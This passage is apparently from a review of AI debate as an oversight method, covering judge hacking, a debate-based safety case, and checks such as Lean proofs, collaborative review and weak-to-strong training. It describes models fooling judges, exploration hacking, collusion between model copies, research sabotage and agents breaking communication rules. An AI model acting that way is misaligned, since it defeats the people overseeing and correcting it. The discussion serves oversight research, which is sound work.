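Developers would also like to know in advance how quickly a judge will fail. This may depend on the gap in ability between model and judge, or on the quality of the judge by itself. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate these two explanations by training small Qwen models on grade-school mathematics with eight different judges, in twelve model-judge pairings. There was no critic, so the judge saw a problem and a solution, and its confidence that the answer was right served as the reward.

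The judges accepted more and more answers, but the models did not get measurably better at mathematics. Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points in any pairing, which is within the range of chance. The judge that was fooled most, a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, went from accepting 62% of answers to accepting 100%, while the accuracy of the model in training fell from 33% to 2%. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger of the two models gained about five points, so its earlier failure to improve was due to the judges. The smaller model made no clear gain even with direct rewards.

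The wrong solutions that were accepted were fluent but contained an ordinary mistake. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The model correctly found that they drew 5, 8 and 28, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge accepted this solution, though a critic would only have had to point out the addition error in the last line.

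Wang measured how badly each judge was fooled by dividing the rise in the share of wrong answers it accepted by the largest rise possible. Late in training, this figure was 37% for a Qwen judge with 7 billion (7B) parameters, 67% for an 8B Llama judge and 85% for a 7B OLMo judge, all judging the same small model. Within each family the larger judge was fooled less, but size was a poor predictor across families.

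The judge's skill before training was a better predictor. Wang measured it as the chance that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. More skilled judges tended to be fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the twelve pairings. But the Llama and OLMo judges just mentioned started with almost the same skill, 0.84 and 0.83, and ended up 18 points apart.

A larger gap in ability between the judge and the model did not always protect the judge for longer. The judge had about six times as many parameters as the model in one pairing and about five times as many in another, yet the first pairing reached the halfway mark 3.5 times sooner. With only twelve pairings, though, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge.

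The models in this study were tiny by current standards, and all but one of the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, whereas debate is meant for judges weaker than the models they judge. The faster hacking that Kenton and colleagues saw with a weakened judge fits both explanations, because weakening a judge both lowers its quality and widens the gap between it and the model it judges. The practical lesson is to choose a judge by how well it marks answers to the intended task, then confirm the choice with a short training run.

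### Measuring how much the truth pays

For training, the judge's accuracy is only a stand-in for the quantity that matters, which is how much more a model earns by being right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring that quantity directly. They run a protocol twice on each question, once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for a false one. The agent score difference is

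log(*p*₁) − log(*p*₂),

where *p*₁ is the probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing the AI argue for it, and *p*₂ is the probability the judge gives the false answer after hearing the AI argue for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations.

A judge who believes whatever the AI argues gives each answer a probability of 1 when the AI argues for it, and so scores zero however often the AI is right. The measure therefore doesn't reward the deference that makes open consultancy look good on accuracy. It also removes the need to decide how often a consultant should lie.

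In practice Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use squared errors in place of logarithms, to avoid infinite values. Their formula then simplifies to 2(*p*₁ − *p*₂), which runs from −2 to 2. They tried it on 100 grade-school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge decides without hearing the AI | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
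| Consultancy with questions from the judge | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate rewarded truth the most, but only modestly more than a judge working alone. Consultancy rewarded it far less than either, apparently because the judge's questions gave the consultant more chances to mislead. It made no difference how many turns there were or whether debaters spoke simultaneously or in order. More persuasive debaters gained more from telling the truth, which resembles Khan and colleagues' finding that judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive.

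These models were prompted, not trained, so the results assume that a model told to argue for a falsehood does so about as well as one trained to. The measure would be more informative midway through a training run, when the proposer gives both right and wrong answers without being told to and developers can compare the rewards for each. In the earlier example of the bluffing critic, the judge's accuracy fell from 80% to 56% but the difference in reward between right and wrong answers stayed the same, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have raised an alarm too early.

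An average score can also hide the cases that matter most. If 99 questions score 1.4 and one scores −2, the average is still 1.37, even though the protocol rewards lying as strongly as it can on that one question. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst scores too, because one piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge could cause a catastrophe.

### Conditions for using debate as a reward

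To train on debate verdicts, a developer needs a judge that can already tell right answers from wrong ones on the task, and a set of questions with known answers that are never used for reward. The developer can use these questions to check whether right answers would still earn more reward than wrong ones as training proceeds, on average and in the worst cases. For fuzzy tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger model in place of the answer key when training smaller models. This would reveal many errors, but not those the stronger model shares with the judge.

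Current evidence favors limiting the length of critiques from the start of training, and letting the proposer reply if the judge is weak. The critic's win rate is as important to monitor as the proposer's reward. If the critic starts winning nearly every debate, including those about right answers, the reward no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the run should stop. Until the disagreement about fixed critics is resolved, it is safer to train the critic along with the proposer and to plan for more training, since debate took more steps than RLAIF to reach its peak. When one model plays both roles, learning one may also interfere with learning the other.

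After training, only the proposer's answers should be used. A critic rewarded for every rejection has learned to attack even sound work, so it would be a poor reviewer for people who take its objections at face value.

The task should resemble those on which debate training has worked. So far, the evidence that it produces better answers comes from competition mathematics, where a final answer is either right or wrong and a judge who is unsure can try to solve the problem. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be much harder to detect where correctness is a matter of judgement. Training on research plans or policy reports would therefore be an experiment, and people would have to examine samples of the output throughout.

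Finally, both sides have to try to win. Two copies of a model already inclined to deceive its developers could cooperate to fool the judge, and their rewards would look normal. Kenton and colleagues therefore propose starting debate training with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, and using the competition between them to keep collusion from developing.

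## What a safety argument based on debate must assume

Even if debate produces accurate verdicts and better answers, a developer still has to decide whether the trained system is safe to use. One way to justify that decision is with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what a developer would have to show to argue that a system trained by debate is safe. They call it a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

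Earlier sketches of safety arguments relied on the claim that a model was too weak to do serious harm, or that safeguards would prevent it. The debate sketch has to show that the system won't cause serious harm even though it could, and the main evidence for this is a theory of training rather than test results.

The imagined system is slightly better than people at AI research and works inside the company that built it. Its tasks would take a person 5 to 15 working days. One copy, the oracle, discusses ideas with developers but can't run code. Another copy, the agent, works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It receives a question, runs experiments for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The sketch focuses on the risk that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

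Before anyone uses the paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates it several times, and the paper must pass every debate. Repeating the debate guards against the judge's random errors, but a paper that relies on an error the judge always makes will still pass.

### Four claims and their evidence

The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has made the system good at the debate game.
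2. A system that is good at the game gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the system is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

For the first claim, being good at the game means reaching an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy. The developer needs a proof that debaters with realistic computing power can play this well, and training records in which the rewards have levelled off. But rewards could also level off at a local equilibrium, where small changes in policy don't help but a large one would. Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence that this won't happen. Computers can quickly solve games of this type when a table can list every situation, but no table could list every possible debate. Training might also take a very long time to turn knowledge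 gained from experience into step-by-step arguments.

Nobody can check the second claim against known answers, because debate is meant for questions that have none. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary procedure that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge for a verdict at the end of each line of argument. With ten possible replies at each of eight turns, the judge would have to give 100 million verdicts, whereas a debate follows one line and needs one verdict. The developer would have to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, then show that those answers are nearly always true.

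The proof has to rule out obfuscated arguments, and the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to do this. Even the exhaustive procedure could go wrong if a debater used a word in different senses in different subclaims, as one expert did with the iceberg's "displacement". A judge who saw the subclaims one at a time might approve them all. Cross-examination catches this trick but prover-estimator debate doesn't, and Buhl and colleagues hope a later protocol will combine the two.

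The argument needs the third claim because good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Irving recalled a DeepMind model called Sparrow, which had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The sketch's remedy is to keep training the system while it is in use. Debaters argue over every answer and action, and developers regularly update the model with the same reward as before. The developer would have to show that updates come often enough and reach every copy.

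### Average error and single decisions

For the fourth claim, the developer estimates how many bad actions a successful sabotage would require, then shows that the agent can't take that many in one run. Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if the system had chosen it to do the most harm.

The guarantee from training covers only the average error rate. Suppose a system completes 10,000 small research tasks with an error rate of 1%, so about 100 results are wrong. If each wrong result wastes two days of work before somebody repeats the experiment and corrects it, the total loss is 200 days. If each task represents ten days of work, the system has done 100,000 days of work, so this loss is acceptable.

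Now suppose the same system makes one irreversible decision, such as whether to release a model that could copy itself to computers around the world. Nobody could correct a mistake, and there are no other decisions to average it over. The 1% error rate is also an average across all tasks, so the chance of error on this decision could be much higher. If 100 of the 10,000 tasks are critical, the system could get all of them wrong and everything else right, and its error rate would still be 1%.

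Buhl and colleagues suggest a formula for the most that the errors could cost in total, up to a constant factor:

ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*.

Here *T* is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, *k* is the delay before retraining, and ε′ is the error rate that remains at equilibrium. The first term is the loss while training catches up, which shrinks per decision as *T* grows. The second is the loss from errors that debate doesn't correct, which stays the same per decision. In the example, the second term is 2 × 0.01 × 10,000, or 200 days. If ρ is the loss from a catastrophe, the bound isn't reassuring however long the system runs.

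A low average error rate does not rule out sabotage, even sabotage that takes many steps. Suppose each run of the agent contains 200 actions and sabotage takes 20 bad ones. At an error rate of 1%, a run contains two bad actions on average, and if errors are independent, the chance of 20 in one run is below one in a trillion. But an agent that behaves perfectly in nine runs and takes 20 bad actions in the tenth also has an error rate of 1%. The developer therefore needs a limit on the errors within each run, or evidence that the agent can't concentrate its errors in a few runs.

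Small tasks can also contribute to one large decision. For example, a company might use many of the system's results to judge whether its next model is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that treating such results as independent when they aren't makes the safety assessment overconfident.

For decisions that allow no mistakes, Buhl and colleagues suggest holding debates about many candidate actions before the system takes any of them. They also think it plausible that people are less likely to misjudge the most serious errors. They are far from confident that these ideas will work.

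### Exploration hacking

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries. A model that understands this could avoid a behaviour so that training never reinforces it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. For example, a critic might know an objection that would win every debate on some subject but never raise it. Its reward would level off, and training would appear to have finished. Even if the critic raised the objection once in a million debates on average, a run of 100,000 debates would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

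The first claim therefore needs what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to get robust guarantees and call this a major gap. One idea is to freeze the proposer and train the critic further against it. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it had not been holding back. Another is to sample many arguments from a model the developer trusts and use the best of them to estimate how much a debater should have been able to discover. Researchers could also deliberately build models that exploration-hack and test countermeasures on them.

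This approach spares the developer from having to define or detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. The developer only has to measure whether the model forgoes reward. But this measurement is much less useful if the reward is flawed, because a model that explores more thoroughly may just find more of the judge's weaknesses.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) analyses the incentives of AI agents whose aims and abilities are unknown. In its economic model, an agent can conceal an ability but can't fake one it lacks. By the same logic, a critic that finds an error the developer planted has shown that it can find such errors, but one that misses it may be unable or unwilling to report it. A planted-error test can therefore establish a minimum for the critic's ability but not a maximum.

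### Collusion between copies

Giving debaters opposed rewards should discourage them from cooperating. But two copies of a model might share a goal outside the game, such as getting certain false claims accepted. They could follow a policy of never attacking each other's claims on that subject. If they take turns as proposer and critic, each can still win half of its debates, so its average reward need not fall.

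If two copies of a model collude in a debate, a copy that stopped colluding would win more often, and training would reinforce its behaviour. But training can't reinforce behaviour that no copy tries, so this collusion is exploration hacking by two players. Training one debater while keeping the other fixed might expose the collusion, unless the debater being trained also holds back. A critic from another developer would be less likely to share the proposer's aims, but it would have to be about as capable as the proposer.

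Copies of a model may not need to communicate to coordinate, because each can expect another copy in the same position to make the same choice. Resetting the datacentre removes any messages left for later runs, but it doesn't prevent this kind of coordination. In the sabotage example, 20 runs could each contribute one of the 20 bad actions. Buhl and colleagues also consider covert cooperation between the agent and the oracle. Agents that can communicate may do so even when the rules forbid it. Clark (2026) describes an incident in *Import AI 472* in which agents limited to reading the internet found a way to pool answers on an obscure German wiki.

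### Dependence on human judgement

Since people can't judge every debate in a training run, a model simulates the human judge in the sketch. The developer must then show that people's verdicts contain little systematic error and that the simulator reproduces them faithfully. The developer could compare people's verdicts with known answers in trial debates about mathematics, but good results might not carry over to questions without known answers. Buhl and colleagues don't know how low the systematic error has to be, and they expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case. The simulator might also deliberately misrepresent human judgement. Because the simulator doesn't need superhuman ability, Buhl and colleagues hope that tests can show it is incapable of this.

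In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find the same dependence on people at every stage of training. People curate the data, express the preferences that models learn from, audit the models and supervise them once they are deployed. The paper identifies five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and limited expertise.

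Debate mainly addresses the judge's limited attention and expertise, by leaving them a smaller, easier question. It doesn't resolve disagreements about values, and Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that depend on them. It also doesn't remove bias from the judge's answer to the last question, although a protocol could let debaters block questions that people tend to get wrong.

Some of the small questions may not have an agreed answer either. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether a newer model is scheming. Existing protocols assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree on a question like this.

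Judges may also get worse over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that if the people rating a model can no longer think critically about its work, training on their approval will reward the conditions that make oversight ineffective. It recommends auditing approval against independent measures of oversight quality. That advice applies to the debate sketch too, because training continues for as long as the system is in use, so testing the judges only before deployment would not be enough.

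### Honest answers and good goals

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. A model could meet that definition simply because correct answers are rewarded, while having quite different goals. Similarly, an accountant who answers every question truthfully may still be planning to embezzle money, and will not reveal the plan if nobody asks about it.

The sketch narrows this gap by having debates about the agent's actions as well as its answers, for example whether an action is the right next step for the research question. But several steps may be equally good. The agent could repeatedly choose among ten equally promising projects and always avoid those that would help people detect deception by AI. Each choice would survive a debate, but together they would hold back safety research. Buhl and colleagues recognise that individually harmless choices can be harmful in combination,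 and say that other methods may be needed to catch this.

Even if all four claims hold, debate can't certify the following:

- That a paper leaves its readers with the right impression. A paper can mislead through its emphasis even if every statement in it is true.
- That a rejected claim is false. Some truths may be knowable only through long experience, and the debaters may have no argument that a judge could follow.
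- That the system will behave well after online training stops. Outsiders may need to verify that the company keeps to the procedure, and the company may need evidence that the agent can't switch the training off.
- That talking to the system is safe. The oracle could manipulate developers, or they could come to rely on it too much, so it needs a separate safety case.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on superintelligence

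Researchers disagree about whether any argument of this kind could cover superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In August 2026, Irving debated the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. Yudkowsky's opening position was that aligning superintelligence is roughly beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them (*Transcript*, gustaf, 2026). Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

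Yudkowsky's case rests largely on an AI's goals. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, states that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals and that these are very likely to be the wrong ones. If so, a record of honest answers would be weak evidence of safety, because a model could win debates honestly while that served its goals, then act differently once people could no longer correct it.

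The safety case that Irving co-wrote partly answers this concern. It treats every remaining error as hostile and aims to keep such errors too few to matter, so it doesn't require the system's goals to be good. This works only where no single error is disastrous, and Buhl and colleagues concede that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet that condition. They hope instead to use debate on earlier systems, which could help work out how to align later ones.

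Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky without being confident in current methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that none of them definitely works at scale and that obfuscated arguments still lack a good solution. Irving also expects a "phase shift" when models pass human ability, since all the evidence so far comes from weaker systems. Today's models lose accuracy after a couple of exchanges in a debate, whereas people can argue for hours. Irving also sees no strong reason to expect a model that cheats in small ways to behave better when it can do more damage.

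Irving nonetheless thinks that the AI companies' mixture of methods could work. He plans to study the obstacles before superintelligence arrives, using mathematical models and small experiments designed to reproduce them, to find out which methods are likely to keep working. Paul Christiano, another of the three researchers who proposed debate in 2018, thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

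For now, the evidence supports Irving's doubts more clearly than the hope that research will overcome them. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues judged that their argument was not strong with the techniques then available, and suggested combining it with independent evidence, such as tests that tempt a model to misbehave. The later proof for prover-estimator debate strengthens the second claim for arguments that meet its stability condition. It doesn't show that training will find the equilibrium, and the small models that Guan and Hou trained on the protocol ended up far from it.

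## How to choose between debate and other checks

Buhl and colleagues recommend backing up debate with independent evidence. For many tasks, another check also uses fewer resources or is more reliable than debate, so before choosing debate, people need to know what each alternative requires and how it has performed compared with debate.

### Tests and formal proof

Persuasive wording has no effect on test suites or proof checkers. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step of a mathematical argument follows from what came before.

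In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which it had found using a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. The result means that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone through it and understood it.

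Lean can check a proof, but it can't check whether the formal theorem is the one people meant. The conjecture concerns polynomials of degree *d* in variables that are each 0 or 1, with values between 0 and 1 and variance *v*. It states that changing some variable moves the value, on average, by at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, however many variables there are. If the formal version had let this bound shrink as the number of variables grew, Lean would still have accepted a proof, but the theorem would have been easy to prove and would have had no consequences for quantum computers. Someone therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it relies on. The physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean version of this proof, as InternetUA reported in *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026).

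Lean checks every line of a formal proof without needing a critic, and reading a theorem's statement is far less work than reading its proof. The AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*), which would take a person 201 days to read at one line per second without a break. A debate could narrow a dispute over that many lines to a single line in 25 halvings, but only if the critic could tell which half contained the error.

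A certificate also doesn't explain the proof. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October, only some had Lean certificates, and people had understood almost none of the proofs. Someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true can rely on its certificate, but anyone who wants to reuse the ideas still needs an explanation. Results without certificates need another check.

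Tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only the inputs somebody tried. If a program fails on one input in 1,000, then 1,000 random tests have a 63% chance of exposing the fault, and 3,000 have a 95% chance. All of them may miss a fault that appears only for an empty list, but a critic that reads the code can suggest that input. Tests and critics therefore work well together, and critics can also reveal mistakes in the tests, as they did with BigCodeBench.

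### The judge alone, or with one critique

A judge model working alone uses the least compute of the checks that need neither tests nor a formal statement. It does well when it has something to compare the answer with. In experiments by Laddha and colleagues, judges received a reference answer, and the best of them, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, agreed with a program's marking 89.55% of the time, using at most ten tokens per verdict. The best judges scored 92% to 97% on mathematics but only 76% to 80% on a test of common sense, where matching an answer to the reference helps less.

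Without a reference to check against, the judge has to find errors itself. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, when debate helped, a single critique gave nearly all the benefit. Anyone proposing full debate for verdicts should therefore show that it beats both a single critique and the judge alone.

### Splitting the work into narrow checks

Another approach is to list the ways an answer could be wrong and give each one to a separate checker. For a data analysis, one checker might look for patients counted twice and another for results missing from the final table. This covers every item on the list, even where no one suspects a problem, whereas debate follows one disputed point and relies on the critic to choose it.

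Assigning a separate checker to each type of error requires a nearly complete list of those types. It also tends to miss errors that come from a combination of steps, such as two that are each reasonable but rest on incompatible assumptions. If each of 50 checkers independently raises a false alarm on 2% of sound answers, 64% of sound answers will receive at least one. Someone has to be able to dismiss these false alarms quickly.

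Little direct evidence compares debate with splitting the work into narrow checks. In the research note *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found that debate was little or no better than a lone judge at reviewing research code for sabotage. Many narrow checks run in parallel did better than the lone judge, but the difference was within noise.

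### Collaborative review

In collaborative review, two models work together to find the right answer, and either may switch answers. Two teams have directly compared collaborative review with debate.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In debate, each model defended its original answer. In the collaborative version, the models looked for the premise or step that caused their disagreement, and each then kept its answer or adopted the other's. In a third version, the judge read separate cases from two models that hadn't seen each other's arguments. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, both much weaker than the models presenting the answers. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

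| Advisers | Judge alone | Debate | Two separate cases | Collaborative review | Better adviser's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 52.2 | 59.3 | 56.5 | 64.4 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 46.3 | 54.6 | 67.6 | 64.9 |
| Average | 19.6 | 49.2 | 57.0 | 62.1 | 64.6 |

Debate scored much higher than the judge alone because the advisers had already narrowed the choice to two answers, one of them right. Picking between those two at random would have scored 50%, so on average the debate itself added nothing. Always accepting the better adviser's answer would have scored about 65%, and collaborative review beat that with only one of the two pairs.

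Collaborative review also left the judge little to decide. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 out of 607, so it nearly always accepted wrong answers too. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how well two cooperative models settle a disagreement. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, collaborative review led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by about three points with stronger ones.

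Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, tested whether models could detect errors in answers written by GPT-4. They measured performance with F2, a score that penalises missed errors more than false alarms. Collaborative review scored 12 to 37 points higher than competitive debate. When the two models were about equally able, it scored only 2.1 to 2.6 points higher than the better one working alone. The extra computation doesn't explain this lead, because collaborative review also beat repeated sampling from one model with the same number of tokens.

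F2 can give a high score to a checker that raises too many alarms. If 60% of the answers contained an error, a checker that flagged every answer would score 0.88. In a single run with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, collaborative review scored 76 on F1, GPT-4o-mini alone scored 75 and competitive debate scored 60. Competitive debate was clearly worse on both measures, but collaborative review had only a small advantage over a single model.

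The collaborative version also had features that could have helped on their own. Software checked that quotations were exact, and the models had to look for weaknesses in their own claims. They skipped the discussion when their first answers agreed, while the competitive debaters argued over every answer. Letting the competitive debaters skip those cases too improved their results, but they still did worse than the collaborative models. The competitive debaters often invented evidence or misread the task's requirements. The judge was the same model as one of them, so it was as capable as that debater.

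Chen and colleagues also prove that competitive debate can have an equilibrium in which the judge learns nothing from the arguments. In their analysis, collaborative debaters can only help, because their goal is assumed to be informing the judge. The main dispute between the two approaches is whether developers can give real models that goal. Jiang and colleagues likewise assume that advisers follow instructions, and they consider both methods similarly vulnerable to a dishonest adviser.

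Neither team trained its models on the verdicts. A shared reward for agreement would also reward two copies of a model for agreeing on a falsehood. The evidence so far supports collaborative review when the judge is very weak and the advisers are trustworthy. Debate seems more useful when the judge can follow the argument and one adviser may be dishonest, but the support for this is mainly theoretical.

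### Training a strong model on weak labels

Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a model instead of checking one answer. A weak supervisor labels many examples, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The stronger model is meant to learn the task without copying the supervisor's mistakes. This can work only if the stronger model already has most of the ability the task requires.

Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap the student recovers:

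(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 65%, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that encouraging the student to make confident predictions raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% where the gap between the models was largest. In the example, that would raise the student's score from 65% to about 76%.

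Strong students can also learn the wrong labels too well. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. Simply removing the wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions, so the student does badly on hard ones. The paper's method improves both the labels and the questions, and on mathematics it recovered up to 100% of the gap for some models.

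Debate can supply better labels for training a strong model. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two models argue for and against a proposed answer to a science question over several rounds. A weak model reads their final explanations and labels the answer, and the strong model trains on those labels. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Lang, Huang and Li trained the weak model on correct labels with the debate as context, and used several weak models together to cope with long arguments. They report that the combination aligned the strong model better on a standard set of language tasks.

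If the developer collects all the labels before training, the student can't search for arguments that fool the judge, as it could if debate were used as a reward. The student can still learn any mistake the judge makes regularly, so the labels need the same audit as any other verdicts. This use of debate is most attractive when a developer has thousands of similar tasks and a small set of correct labels to start from.

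### Seven questions in order

The questions below are ordered roughly by how much effort they take to answer, starting with the least. Someone facing an irreversible decision should answer the sixth first, because that answer may rule out relying on debate regardless of the others.

| Question | Debate is a poor choice if | Use instead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a cheaper source of truth? | A test, a proof checker, an answer key or a full reading settles the matter | That source | Good evidence |
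| 2. Can the answer be broken into steps the judge can check? | It depends on an overall impression, or on steps the judge can't assess | Experts who can judge the whole | Theorems and staged human debates |
| 3. What does the judge lack? | It lacks nothing, or the dispute is about values | The judge alone, or people with authority to decide | Experiments with fixed debaters |
| 4. Does the audit pass on labelled examples like the real ones? | The critic is no better than the judge, or the judge copies the critic | The judge alone, or a better judge | Five pairs of models |
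| 5. Is the output a verdict or a reward? | It is a reward, and no held-out labelled questions exist | Expert labels, with weak-to-strong training if they are few | Mostly competition mathematics |
| 6. What does one error cost? | A single error would be disastrous | A human decision supported by independent evidence | Judgement |
| 7. Is the gain worth the computation and the judge's time? | The check costs more than the errors it prevents | Spot checks, or no check | Arithmetic on estimated costs |

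The evidence for the first question is the strongest. Judges who could read a source did better than judges who heard a debate about it, and training on an answer key worked better than training on debate verdicts. But the person who needs the answer has to be able to use the source without much time or effort. Translating a claim into Lean, for example, may take longer than resolving the dispute some other way.

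For the second question, the developer can write out one sample answer as a chain of claims and give the final claims to the intended judge. If the claims are few and the developer can list them in advance, narrow checks can cover them all. Debate is more useful when there are too many claims to check and a critic can tell which ones deserve attention. If a single wrong step would make a long argument fail and no critic could find that step, the developer must choose between a formal proof and a different argument. There is no fixed rule for how much the judge must be able to check.

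The answer to the third question determines the form of the check. A judge that lacks information needs verified quotations from both sides, while one that lacks reasoning ability needs checkable objections. The two cases can be hard to distinguish, because interpreting a quotation from a specialist text may require reasoning.

The examples in the audit have to closely resemble the real task. Laddha and colleagues found that Phi-4, the best of their judges at marking answers right or wrong, ranked only ninth at scoring the quality of conversations. An audit on programming problems is therefore weak evidence about how a judge will handle research plans. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides answers with the errors marked, which can be used to test critics and debates.

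If the output is a verdict, it makes sense to start with one critique and add rounds only if the audit shows that they help. If the output is a reward, the conditions for debate training also apply.

How much error a user should accept depends on how the answer will be used, so experiments can't determine it. A 1% error rate may be fine for a literature search whose results other people will check, but unacceptable for a decision to release a dangerous system. When the error rate is too high, debate may still be acceptable if the user can make the errors harmless, for example by running a program in a test environment before using it. This often takes less effort than improving the judge.

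The last question needs an estimate of costs. In the invented audit from the discussion of critics, the judge working alone accepted 50 of 80 wrong answers. Suppose one critique reduces this to 20, and the judge is a person paid $60 an hour who spends two extra minutes on each answer. For 1,000 answers in the same proportions, the critiques prevent 150 wrong acceptances and cause ten extra wrong rejections. The judge's extra time costs $2,000, and computation at $0.02 per answer adds $20. Leaving aside the ten extra rejections, each prevented error costs about $13.50, so the critique is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than that amount of damage.

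With a human judge, the judge's time accounts for nearly all of the cost in this example. A longer debate between stronger models might add very little to the computing cost but still be too expensive because someone has to read it.

### Finding a clause in a long contract

Suppose a company wants to know whether a 150-page contract forbids it from working with a competitor. The contract has about 60,000 words and would take a person roughly four hours to read. No study covered here tested debate on contracts, so this case relies on an analogy to the experiments on hidden stories.

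A text search comes first, but the contract may express the restriction without using the word "exclusive", so a model should then read the whole document. If the company doesn't want to depend on one reading, it can have a model check each page separately for anything that restricts the company's other business. If the model wrongly flags 1% of pages, the lawyer would spend a few minutes dismissing one or two irrelevant passages.

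An opponent becomes useful once somebody has found a clause, because text elsewhere may limit it. For example, page 12 may forbid work with "Restricted Parties", while a definition on page 90 excludes companies below a certain size. One model should quote the text that supports the restriction, and the other should quote whatever weakens it. Software checks that each quotation is genuine, and the lawyer reads the quotations in context. One round of debate is probably enough.

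A claim that a contract contains no relevant clause is harder to support than a claim that one exists. If each of two models misses a relevant clause 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time. Two copies of the same model may miss the same clauses, which would keep the combined rate close to 10%. The company can estimate the combined rate using contracts in which lawyers have already marked the relevant clauses, along with some that contain none.

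If a mistake would only delay a routine purchase, this check is probably enough. Before a merger, a lawyer should read the contract in full. Quotations alone can't settle whether a court would enforce the clause.

### Checking a program with a good test suite

Here the first question is usually enough to decide. The developer runs the tests and can reject any program that fails, with no need for a debate. If the purpose is training, the developer can use the test results as the reward and hold back some tests to detect a model that has learned to pass only the ones used in training.

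A program that passes its tests may still have bugs that the tests miss. One critic can look for an input that breaks the program, and the developer can run the program on that input instead of asking a judge to assess the critic's reasoning. If the critic invented the bug, the run wastes only a moment of computing time. This use of a critic has the best evidence behind it, since the critics that helped judges on programming problems often did so by naming such an input.

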